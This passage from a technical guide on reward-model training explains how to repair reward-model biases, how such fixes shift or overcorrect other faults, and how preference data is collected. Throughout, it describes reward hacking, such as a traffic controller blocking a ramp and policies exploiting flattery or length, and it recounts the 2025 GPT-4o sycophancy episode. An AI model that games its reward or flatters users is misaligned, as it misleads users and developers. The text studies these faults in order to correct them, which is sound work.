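When new pairs do need human labels, a developer can save money by having an AI model label everything and asking people to label only the doubtful pairs. Xu and colleagues find these pairs with a reward model trained on the AI's labels. They sort the training pairs by the margin by which the reward model scores the AI's preferred response above the other. A large positive margin suggests an easy pair with a correct label. A small or negative margin means the reward model could not fit the label, often because the label contradicts what the model learned from most of the other labels.

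They reverse the AI's labels at the very bottom of this ranking, where the disagreement is strongest, and have people label the pairs just above. They then train the next reward model on the human-labelled pairs, repeated several times, and on the AI-labelled pairs with large margins. They leave out pairs from the uncertain middle at first and add more of them as the labels improve.

On the Helpful-Harmless data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Choosing the same number of pairs at random gave far smaller gains. Per human label, targeting raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on the Helpful-Harmless data and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

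An accuracy near 90% is surprisingly high for the Helpful-Harmless data. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, reported 67% to 74% for their own reward models on helpfulness comparisons, so the test pairs here were probably easier or had cleaner labels. This matters less for the comparison between targeted and random labelling, because both used the same test.

Weighting and cleaning together made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human-labelled pairs nor left out the uncertain ones, five iterations of human labelling raised accuracy on the Helpful-Harmless data only from 75.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when they did both. They removed the two measures together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

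The method may work poorly for flattery. It relies on the AI's mistakes standing out from its other labels, but a labeller that consistently favours praise makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a reward model can learn that pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three AI judges available in 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a reward model learned this preference, flattering answers would win by large margins, and Xu and colleagues have people check only a small sample of the large-margin pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the data. For flattery, a developer would want to add a sample of flattering answers to that check.

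### Learning a correction to an existing reward

A developer can keep the existing reward fixed and learn a correction to add to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this for hand-written rewards, which are common outside language modelling. In one of its problems, a program controls some of the cars on a motorway, and the reward is the average speed of traffic. The program earns a high reward by blocking the entry ramp, which keeps other cars from joining and slowing traffic down.

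The new reward is the hand-written one plus a correction g, which a neural network learns from preferences. Each comparison sets a run of the current policy against a run of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. With τ for a run, the network minimises

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs ranked correctly + λ₂ × average of g(τ_preferred)² over pairs ranked wrongly

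Here "ranked correctly" means that the hand-written reward already agreed with the label. The λ₁ term keeps the correction near zero on those pairs. To fix a pair that the hand-written reward gets wrong, the network could raise the score of ordinary driving or lower the score of blocking the ramp. The λ₂ term penalizes raising the preferred run's score, so the network mostly lowers the other run's score. This suits hand-written rewards whose error is overrating some behavior. Both terms weaken over successive updates, in case the hand-written reward is wrong in other ways.

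Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world about watering tomatoes. They simulated the preference labels from the true reward instead of collecting them from people. Within the number of preferences allowed, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four problems, including learning a reward from scratch. After two updates it was already ahead in every problem except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. Replacing its three-part loss with the ordinary preference loss made training less stable and led to lower returns. Training much longer against the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic or pandemic problems, but it eventually made insulin dosing worse.

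None of these problems involved a language model, but the preference for lowering scores might still carry over. To correct flattery, training could raise the scores of frank answers or lower those of flattering ones. Raising the scores of frank answers could also make blunt, unhelpful answers outscore good ones on other prompts. The λ₂ term would discourage such increases if it were applied to an existing reward model. The idea is plausible but would need its own test.

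### Penalties and projections

The simplest fix needs no preference pairs at all. The developer writes a rule or trains a detector for the fault and subtracts a fixed amount, c, from the reward whenever it fires:

r_new = r − c × (1 if the answer contains the fault, otherwise 0)

If a flattering sentence adds 0.8 to the score, setting c = 0.8 cancels it. The weak point is the detector, because flattery it misses still earns the full 0.8, and further training will favour whatever wording gets past it.

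A penalty can also look right on average across prompts but be wrong within a single prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, makes this point about length. Developers often set a length penalty so that length and score show no relation when all prompts are pooled. But best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to a single prompt, where the relation may be quite different.

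Fein and colleagues propose a correction inside the reward model, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. Just before the reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The developer collects these vectors for a group of examples with the fault and a matching group without it, and takes the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length one, this difference gives a direction p. The developer then removes the part of h that lies along p:

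h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The parameter α, usually 1, sets the strength of the fix. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the score falls by α(w · p)(p · h). With α = 1, the fix removes the average score gap between the two groups of examples exactly, because their average values of h differ only along p. It also works on new answers only if the fault shifts h in much the same direction in those answers.

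That seems to be roughly true for length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Correct answers averaged 171 words, wrong answers 184, and padded correct answers 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, had the opposite bias and often preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. The projection reduced the bias in both directions without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

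The correction also reduced a bias against expressing uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, the models preferred hedged answers on questions where they had ranked the plain answers incorrectly and direct answers on the rest, whereas a cruder fix might have rewarded hedging everywhere.

Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy is hard to remove along one direction, as is a reward model's bias toward the writing style of particular language models. They attribute this to such features being context-dependent and entangled with signals of quality. An opening compliment looks like a simpler feature than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, so it may be easier to remove. Still, a developer with a flattering assistant should expect to need preference pairs or a penalty as well.

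### Narrow fixes at Meta

The published account of Meta's character chatbot includes three faults that the team corrected while the product was in use.

| Fault | Changes to the policy's training | Change to the reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeat themselves until they hit the length limit | Found the prompts that set off the loops by counting tokens; left the end-of-answer marker out of the loss in preference training | A penalty on long answers during reinforcement learning | 57.8% lower rate of loops in live traffic |
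| Overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and broken formatting | An automatic filter cleaned the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement-learning prompts | None listed | 60% fewer repeated phrases in live traffic |
| English replies to users writing in Hindi, and translations nobody asked for | New fine-tuning and preference data built from failures in live traffic | Extra preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English | Wrong-language replies down from 75% to 1.5%, and translations from 64.4% to 1.1%, on a hard test set |

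The Hindi case is the closest of the three to the procedure for flattery, because anyone can recognise the fault and the pairs target it directly. The improvement was very large, but Nie and colleagues do not separate the effect of the extra pairs from that of the new fine-tuning data. The test set also consisted of hard cases, so ordinary Hindi speakers did not encounter a 75% failure rate.

For urgent faults in safety or style, the team relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without consulting a reward model. For an answer y₊ labelled better than y₋, the loss is

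loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)])

where π₀ is the policy before this training. Lowering the loss makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Nie and colleagues run DPO on a small data set after supervised fine-tuning and describe it as a "small patch". The data include safety and image-generation pairs, along with older general pairs to preserve other abilities. They say that it works well in production but give no measurements of its separate effect.

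These fixes act on different parts of the system:

| Fix | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The reward model's weights |
| Falsely scored answers (Pathmanathan and Huang) | The reward model's weights |
| Targeted human labels (Xu and colleagues) | The reward model's weights, or only the policy if the relabelled pairs go straight into DPO |
| Learned correction (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | A second network that adds to an unchanged reward |
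| Penalty term | The reward used to train the policy, with the reward model unchanged |
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | How the reward model computes a score, with its weights unchanged |
| DPO patch or cleaned fine-tuning data (Nie and colleagues) | Only the policy |

Later training can undo a patch that changes only the policy. At Meta, reinforcement learning comes after DPO, so a reward model that still favoured English would have pushed the repaired policy back towards English replies. That is probably why the team corrected the reward model too. They also use reward models to select answers for the next version's fine-tuning data and to compare candidate versions. An uncorrected bias could therefore return through the training data and make a version that answers properly in Hindi look worse than one that does not.

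## What narrow fixes break or leave behind

Even if a fix stops the reward model from scoring a flattering answer above an equally good frank one, a policy trained against the corrected reward will exploit its remaining faults. Another fault may grow as flattery shrinks, or the fix may have removed something users wanted. A small change to the reward can also weaken an older part of it that was limiting another fault.

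### When optimisation moves to another fault

A reward model's faults often involve features that are correlated in the answers it scores. Hedged answers, for instance, tend to be longer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that fixing one fault therefore shifts the others, and that training can end up exploiting a correlated fault instead.

In the simplest case they analyse, the features of answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose flattery earns g points per unit and a fix removes exactly that. In the optimal policy's answers, the average of any other feature j then changes by

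change in j = −(g/β) × Cov(j, flattery)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and Cov is the covariance in the starting policy's answers. With features measured in standard deviations, take g = 0.1 and β = 0.05. If flattering answers tend to sound less certain, with a correlation of −0.3, the fix makes the policy's answers 0.6 standard deviations more certain, although nobody changed the reward for certainty. True quality follows the same formula. If flattering answers happen to be slightly better than average, with a correlation of 0.1, the fix lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

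Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea with a length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer, with four training runs at each setting.

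| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Confidence the model states in its trivia answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers it drops when a user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

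The penalty shortened answers as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points under the stronger penalty. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this drop. Stated confidence rose but became less informative. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

The proposed explanation is that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. The figures only partly support this. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and too strong a penalty might have damaged the answers directly. The confidence interval for the 41% is 29% to 52%, so the four runs probably varied a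 good deal. The experiment does show that a penalty on one feature can do serious harm to others, since the runs without a penalty kept the original accuracy.

Flattery is also correlated with other features, though the direction is uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a fix for flattery might lengthen answers and that a length penalty might encourage flattery. In the GRPO runs, however, measured sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues with the opposite result, in which a policy that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy showed more of both.

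Retraining a reward model on new pairs can also change its other faults. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases, using pairs of answers that differed only in one formatting feature. The original model preferred the answer with a list in 68.5% of pairs and the retrained model in 84%, although the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. With 200 pairs per feature, the increase for lists is too large to be explained by chance.

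A very small number of preference pairs can introduce a bias. When Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a data set, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%, although the new pairs made up only 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs). They had first removed every old pair that contained a list, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary data set, where some pairs may favour responses without lists. A fix for flattery could still introduce this bias by accident, because listing mistakes is a natural way to criticise a cover letter, so the preferred responses may contain more lists.

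### When the fix overcorrects

Many features that a reward model overvalues are useful in moderation. For example, some questions need a long answer, so a fix that makes the reward model ignore length also removes some evidence of answer quality.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues compared two existing length fixes on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. One balances the training data so that preferred answers are shorter as often as they are longer. The other, ODIN, trains one scoring layer for length and another for everything else, then discards the length layer before policy training. They also tested their own method, ALBM, which keeps the length layer and learns how much weight to give it based on the prompt.

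| | Ordinary reward model | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Errors where people chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors where people chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Average answer length after policy training | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |

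Errors more than doubled on pairs where people chose the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they did not check whether the questions called for detail. A rule that always picks the longer answer would get all of these pairs right and all the others wrong, so removing the bias accounts for part of the increase, whatever the questions needed. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm because it also counts the gains on the other pairs. Overall accuracy fell by more than six points on a data set of technical questions and by less than half a point on one of multi-turn conversations.

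The trained policies show overcorrection more clearly. With balanced data, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred these answers to the ordinary policy's in 25% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary policy's in 45%. ODIN's policy nearly tied the ordinary one, winning 28% and losing 31%, although its reward model was the least accurate of the four. ALBM's policy won 37% and lost 28%. These comparisons may overstate the harm from short answers, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predecessor, GPT-4, usually favored long answers more than people did.

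A fix for flattery could overcorrect in the same way. If the answer with praise is labeled worse in every new pair, those pairs give the reward model no examples where praising a good cover letter is the better answer. The policy may then learn to criticize every cover letter, including the good ones.

### When a new signal upsets the balance

Many companies train on a sum of several rewards, and a small addition can cancel the effect of another reward. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

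According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The thumbs reward was a quick, narrow change because it used feedback the company already had, though it was not a repair of a known fault.

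In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself. Such changes can still favor flattery when combined. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's total reward by 0.35, and three separate changes each add 0.15 to the reward for flattery. Any one of them leaves a penalty of 0.20, and any two leave a penalty of 0.05, but all three together produce a bonus of 0.10. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of flattery by e^−1, or about 0.4, under two changes and by e^2, or about 7.4, under all three.

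Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive results from users. Those results had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both depended on whether people liked the answers.

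OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account blames the combination of changes, but OpenAI did not publish experiments that separate their effects. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good.

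### Fixes that held up

Several studies report that a targeted fix left overall accuracy intact. RewardBench scores barely changed after Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on rewritten pairs, and Fein and colleagues say that their projection reduces biases without degrading reward quality. Those results concern the reward model, but other researchers trained a policy against the corrected reward and found that the policy improved.

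*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes a method that estimates how scores rise with length over a large set of answers, then subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on such fixes, report that it raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. They also report that DPO on the corrected scores raised policies' length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues subtract a nonlinear trend. According to the survey, their reward model's accuracy changed by less than one point, and AlpacaEval win rates rose in all seven settings, some with trained policies and some with best-of-n sampling. The survey also covers work by Shen and colleagues (2023), who corrected for length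 during reward modelling. Human judges preferred the resulting policy about 57% of the time.

Five of the 30 works show quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the methods. Twelve others report better quality in the policy's own answers, and the remaining thirteen do not isolate or measure that effect. None of the 30 reports enough about other faults to rule out substitution, though ruling it out is a demanding standard and a lack of measurements is not evidence of harm. A developer might reasonably accept slightly longer answers in exchange for much less flattery, but has to know about the trade to do so, and no work in the survey measured what happened to the policy's confidence.

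### Why a static test can miss the problem

A static test scores a fixed set of answers. The formula given earlier depends on how features are correlated in the policy's own answers, and the fixed set may not reproduce those correlations. Lamparth and colleagues prove that any static test can fail for this reason. They construct four starting policies that share one reward model, one fix and one test set, so the test scores are identical in all four cases. After training, the fix succeeds cleanly in one case and succeeds but shifts another fault in the second. It lowers true quality in the other two, and in one of those it also shifts another fault. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help predict which of these outcomes occurs.

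Their definition of substitution is broad, because it counts any change in how often another fault occurs. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second fault becomes less common. The proof still works if the sign of one correlation is reversed, which makes that fault more common. In principle, a test set drawn from the starting policy can avoid the problem, because the developer can reweight its answers by e^(r/β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable once the trained policy mostly writes answers that the starting policy rarely wrote. Old preference data loses coverage in the same way.

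As with length penalties, a correction can appear to work when answers to all prompts are pooled but fail among answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt and used five reward models to select the best, before and after applying the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. Over all answers together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The selected answers got better for two reward models, got worse for two and stayed about the same for one, and all the differences were small. On mathematics questions, the share of correct answers selected using one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' projection did better in the same test, improving the selected answers for four of the five models on AlpacaEval's general prompts.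 Lamparth's and Fein's papers share authors, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

Ranking tests also don't measure the size of score differences. If retraining doubles every gap between scores, accuracy stays the same, but the policy trains as though the developer had halved the KL penalty. A leftover bonus of 0.1 for flattery would become 0.2, the size that multiplied the odds by 55 in the earlier example.

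A narrow fix can also miss rare wordings. Suppose it misses one kind of compliment, which appears in 1% of answers. A test of 1,000 flattering answers would include about ten with that compliment, so the average bias would look close to zero. But a batch of 64 answers to one prompt has a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) of including at least one. The reward model can then give that answer the highest score in nearly half of all batches, and reinforcement learning can make the wording more common.

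Static accuracy carries some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying label quality, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. A developer can use static accuracy to discard bad candidates, but it is too weak a predictor to show whether a fix is safe to train on.

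### Regression tests for the flattering assistant

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. For the flattery fix, the developers could take 500 new prompts, generate 64 answers to each from the current policy, score them with both the old and corrected reward models, and select the answer each model scores highest. This needs no training, but best-of-64 sampling applies only light pressure. It moves about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies of Stiennon and colleagues, so the developers should follow it with a short reinforcement-learning run using each reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a second starting policy from a different model family.

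The prompts should include weak cover letters, strong ones and factual questions. People, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, then assess the answers. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Before the fix | Fix works | Fault moves | Fix overcorrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak letters called ready to send | 40% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Strong letters called ready to send | 95% | 94% | 93% | 60% |
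| Factual answers that are confident and wrong | 10% | 10% | 24% | 11% |
| Reward model's accuracy on old pairs | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |

The first and last rows look fine in all three versions of the fix. To detect a fault that has moved, the developers have to measure features that the fix did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest length, confidence and sycophancy as a minimum. For a flattery fix, it makes sense to add lists, refusals, and agreement with users who are mistaken. Some of these measures may appear to change by chance. With 500 separate prompts before and after the fix, a rate near 20% has to move by about five points to be distinguishable from chance. With six independent measures, there is a 26% chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% significance threshold when nothing has changed. The developers should repeat any suspicious result on new prompts before acting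 on it.

If the policy has started to invent faults in the strong letters, the fix has overcorrected. The developers can then rerun the test with the fix at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If a weaker version produces better answers than the unfixed reward, the full fix was too strong. If every strength makes answers worse, the fix is removing something useful, and the developers need a more selective one, perhaps using new pairs in which deserved praise wins.

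To check whether a fix has upset the balance between parts of the reward, they have to test the whole reward that the policy will train on, with all planned changes included. They can reuse the test that measured the original fault, adding one flattering sentence to an answer, if they record the change in each part of the reward as well as in the total. In the earlier calculation, this would show a penalty of 0.35 becoming a bonus of 0.10. To find which changes matter, they can then do a short training run with all of them and further runs that each leave one out. They should also compare the spread of scores on the same answers before and after the fix, and adjust β if the spread has changed.

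These tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to measure, so people also need to read a sample of the new policy's answers before release. If experienced readers say that something feels off, as OpenAI's testers did, the developers can delay the release while they identify the problem and write a test for it.

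## Collecting a full round of preferences from current policies

In a full round, developers choose prompts and the policy versions that will answer them, collect comparisons, check the labels and release the batch for training. The prompts and policy versions determine what the data covers, because labellers can judge only the answers they see.

Developers have collected preferences in different ways. Bai and colleagues gathered helpfulness comparisons for Anthropic's assistant in three phases. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger weekly collection for Meta's open chat models. Meta changed the procedure for Llama 3 the following year.

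| | Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Two large collections, then about five weeks of roughly weekly updates | 14 weekly batches | Six rounds |
| Comparisons | 44,000, then 52,000, then 22,000 on helpfulness | 1,418,091 on helpfulness and safety | 82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% other languages |
| Who answers | The first model, then the best of several samples, then several RLHF policies | Two variants of the model, with varied randomness in sampling | Two models with different training data or methods |
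| Weak preferences | Dropped the weakest level | Kept all four levels | Dropped the two weakest of four levels |
| Editing | None | None | Labellers could improve the answer they preferred |

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts can come from labellers or from real users. In the Anthropic and Llama 2 programmes, labellers wrote them, which avoids privacy problems and lets developers request prompts that target particular skills. However, the reward model may then learn mostly about topics that interest a few people. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workforce, they found that about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose requests were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well.

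User traffic is more representative, but it needs a lot of preparation. For Meta's character chatbot, Nie and colleagues first remove private and unsafe material. They then convert the conversations into vectors, group similar ones and thin out the near-duplicates. Finally, they adjust the proportions so that opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample and no character accounts for more than 3%, since a few popular characters could otherwise dominate the round. Traffic also under-represents requests that users have stopped making because the answers were poor, so it makes sense to add some written prompts.

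Developers also have to decide how difficult the prompts should be. Touvron and colleagues started with fairly simple prompts and moved to more complex ones as the model improved. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex after each round in the areas where the model lagged. Once a policy answers easy prompts well, developers learn little from comparing two of its answers to one. If each new policy also answered the same few hundred prompts, developers could more easily separate the effect of new prompts on the reward model's accuracy from the effect of new policies.

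### Choosing which policies answer

The simplest way to get on-policy data is to sample both answers from the newest policy. The reward model has to make the same kind of comparison during reinforcement learning, when it scores many answers by one policy to the same prompt. But RLHF makes a policy's answers more alike.

Suppose the current policy opens 98% of its comments on cover letters with praise. If it writes both answers in each pair, only about 39 pairs in 1,000 will have one comment that opens with praise and one that doesn't. If an older version that praises half the time writes one of the answers, 500 pairs will. Bai and colleagues served several policies at once, drawn from different points in a training run and from different weekly iterations. They could also use the same comparisons to see which policies people preferred, and so track progress without a separate evaluation.

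Mixing policies means that some of the answers are slightly stale. If the newer policy usually wins, the reward model can also fit the labels by recognising that policy's turns of phrase. Drawing both answers from one policy in some pairs and from two policies in others would limit both this shortcut and the shortage of contrasting answers that comes from using only one policy.

Before they had a policy trained with reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to get better answers. They trained a reward model on the first data set, usually drew 16 answers to each message and showed crowdworkers high-scoring ones. Choosing the best of 16 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, so these answers resemble what a small amount of reinforcement learning will produce. Generating so many answers slowed the interface, and the researchers raised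 the crowdworkers' pay after the workers pointed this out.

Some of the answers can come from models that aren't candidates for release. While developing Llama 3, Meta trained expert models for code and for languages other than English, and used them to collect better human annotations in those areas. If the current policy writes only bad Thai, labellers comparing two of its answers can only pick the less bad one, but an expert model can give them a good answer to compare. Expert answers differ more from what the current policy writes, so they can supplement on-policy pairs but not replace them.

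### Collecting the comparisons

In Bai and colleagues' interface, a crowdworker wrote a message, read two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Because the chosen reply always became part of the conversation, later turns followed good answers more often than in normal use. When Nie and colleagues compare two model versions, they pick at random which reply continues the conversation, so neither version benefits from a history in its own style.

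Most programmes also record how strong each preference is. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes that a scale with an even number of levels rules out ties. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues used four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Their helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of the clearest helpfulness pairs but only 54.7% of the least clear ones. As Llama 2 improved, labellers more often faced two good answers, so near-ties made up a growing share of each batch.

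These figures are a reason to discard weak preferences, as some developers do, but doing so can exaggerate a bias. Suppose labellers compare 1,000 flattering answers with frank ones of equal quality. On 400 pairs they have almost no preference and split evenly, and on the other 600 they choose the flattering answer 65% of the time. Over all the pairs they choose it 59% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.36 higher than the frank answer's. Without the near-ties they choose it 65% of the time, and the difference in reward rises to 0.62. A developer could instead keep the near-ties and train the reward model to predict 50% for them.

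Touvron and colleagues kept all four levels and used them to change the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences and zero for near-ties, so training pushes the scores further apart when one answer is clearly better. In Meta's test, a small margin raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. It also made the scores more extreme, which can affect algorithms such as PPO that are sensitive to the scale of the reward. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the data grew.

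Choosing between two answers doesn't provide an example of a better one, so for some Llama 3 prompts, labellers also improved the answer they preferred, by rewriting it or telling the model what to change. This gives three ranked answers, which form three preference pairs. For the cover letter, a labeller could make a frank but cold comment kinder. Editing takes longer than choosing, so it seems best suited to prompts where both answers are poor.

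Instructions can't make labellers notice faults they don't check for. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. An assistant that invents references could therefore go through a full round uncorrected, or even get worse. To catch this, developers would have to pay people to look references up, or check them automatically before labelling.

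### Choosing pairs by expected information

Human labels cost more than generated answers, so a developer can generate many candidate pairs and have people judge the most useful ones. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 possible pairs. One option is to pick the two answers with the closest scores, since the reward model is least certain which of them people will prefer. But the scores may be close because the answers are equally good, in which case the label is nearly random.

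A better measure is how much a label would help to decide between rival reward models that all fit the existing data. The developer trains several reward models, for example on different random samples of the old pairs. For a candidate pair, model m gives answer A a probability p_m of winning, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. The expected information is

I = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

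where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome, in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if the developer knew which reward model was right. Machine-learning researchers call this method Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Here are four candidate pairs, judged by four reward models:

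| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | H(p̄) | Average H(p_m) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct comment against an obviously wrong one | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Two equally good comments | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A detailed comment against a shorter one | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Effusive praise against blunt criticism | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

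The second and fourth pairs have the same average prediction, 50%, but only the fourth is worth labelling. Suppose the developer initially thinks each half of the reward models is equally likely to be right. If the labeller chooses the effusive answer, then by Bayes' rule, the odds shift from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the two models that predicted it. The uncertainty about which half is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, which is the information gain of 0.53 bits in the table.

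The calculation misses errors that all the reward models share. In the earlier padding example, reward models trained on separate halves of the old data all learned the same wrong line, so they would agree about answers with five extra sentences. The expected information would be zero for the very pairs the developer needs. Selected pairs can also be near-copies of one another, since the reward models may disagree about the same thing on hundreds of prompts. Both problems are reasons to choose part of each batch at random and to limit how many pairs come from similar prompts. The test set should be entirely random, because accuracy on pairs chosen for disagreement is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones.

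Results have been mixed. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler version, in which people compared the video clips on which several reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random. Xu and colleagues did much better with targeted labelling than with random selection, but they were looking for errors by an AI labeller, so their method measures something different. Live conversations also limit the approach, because the labeller has to wait while the system generates and scores all the candidates.

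Nie and colleagues use the spread of scores differently, to choose prompts for reinforcement learning. They first tried prompts whose answers had the lowest average scores, but long conversations generally score lower, so romantic role-play turned up four times as often as it should have. They now favour prompts on which one reward model's scores vary widely from answer to answer. A wide spread means the policy has better and worse answers to learn from, but it doesn't show that the reward model's ranking of those answers is uncertain, so it is a poor guide to which pairs need human labels.

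### Checking the labels

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers comes from about 320 comparisons, so it has a margin of error of about five points. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of how noisy one label is. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each person finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

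q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63

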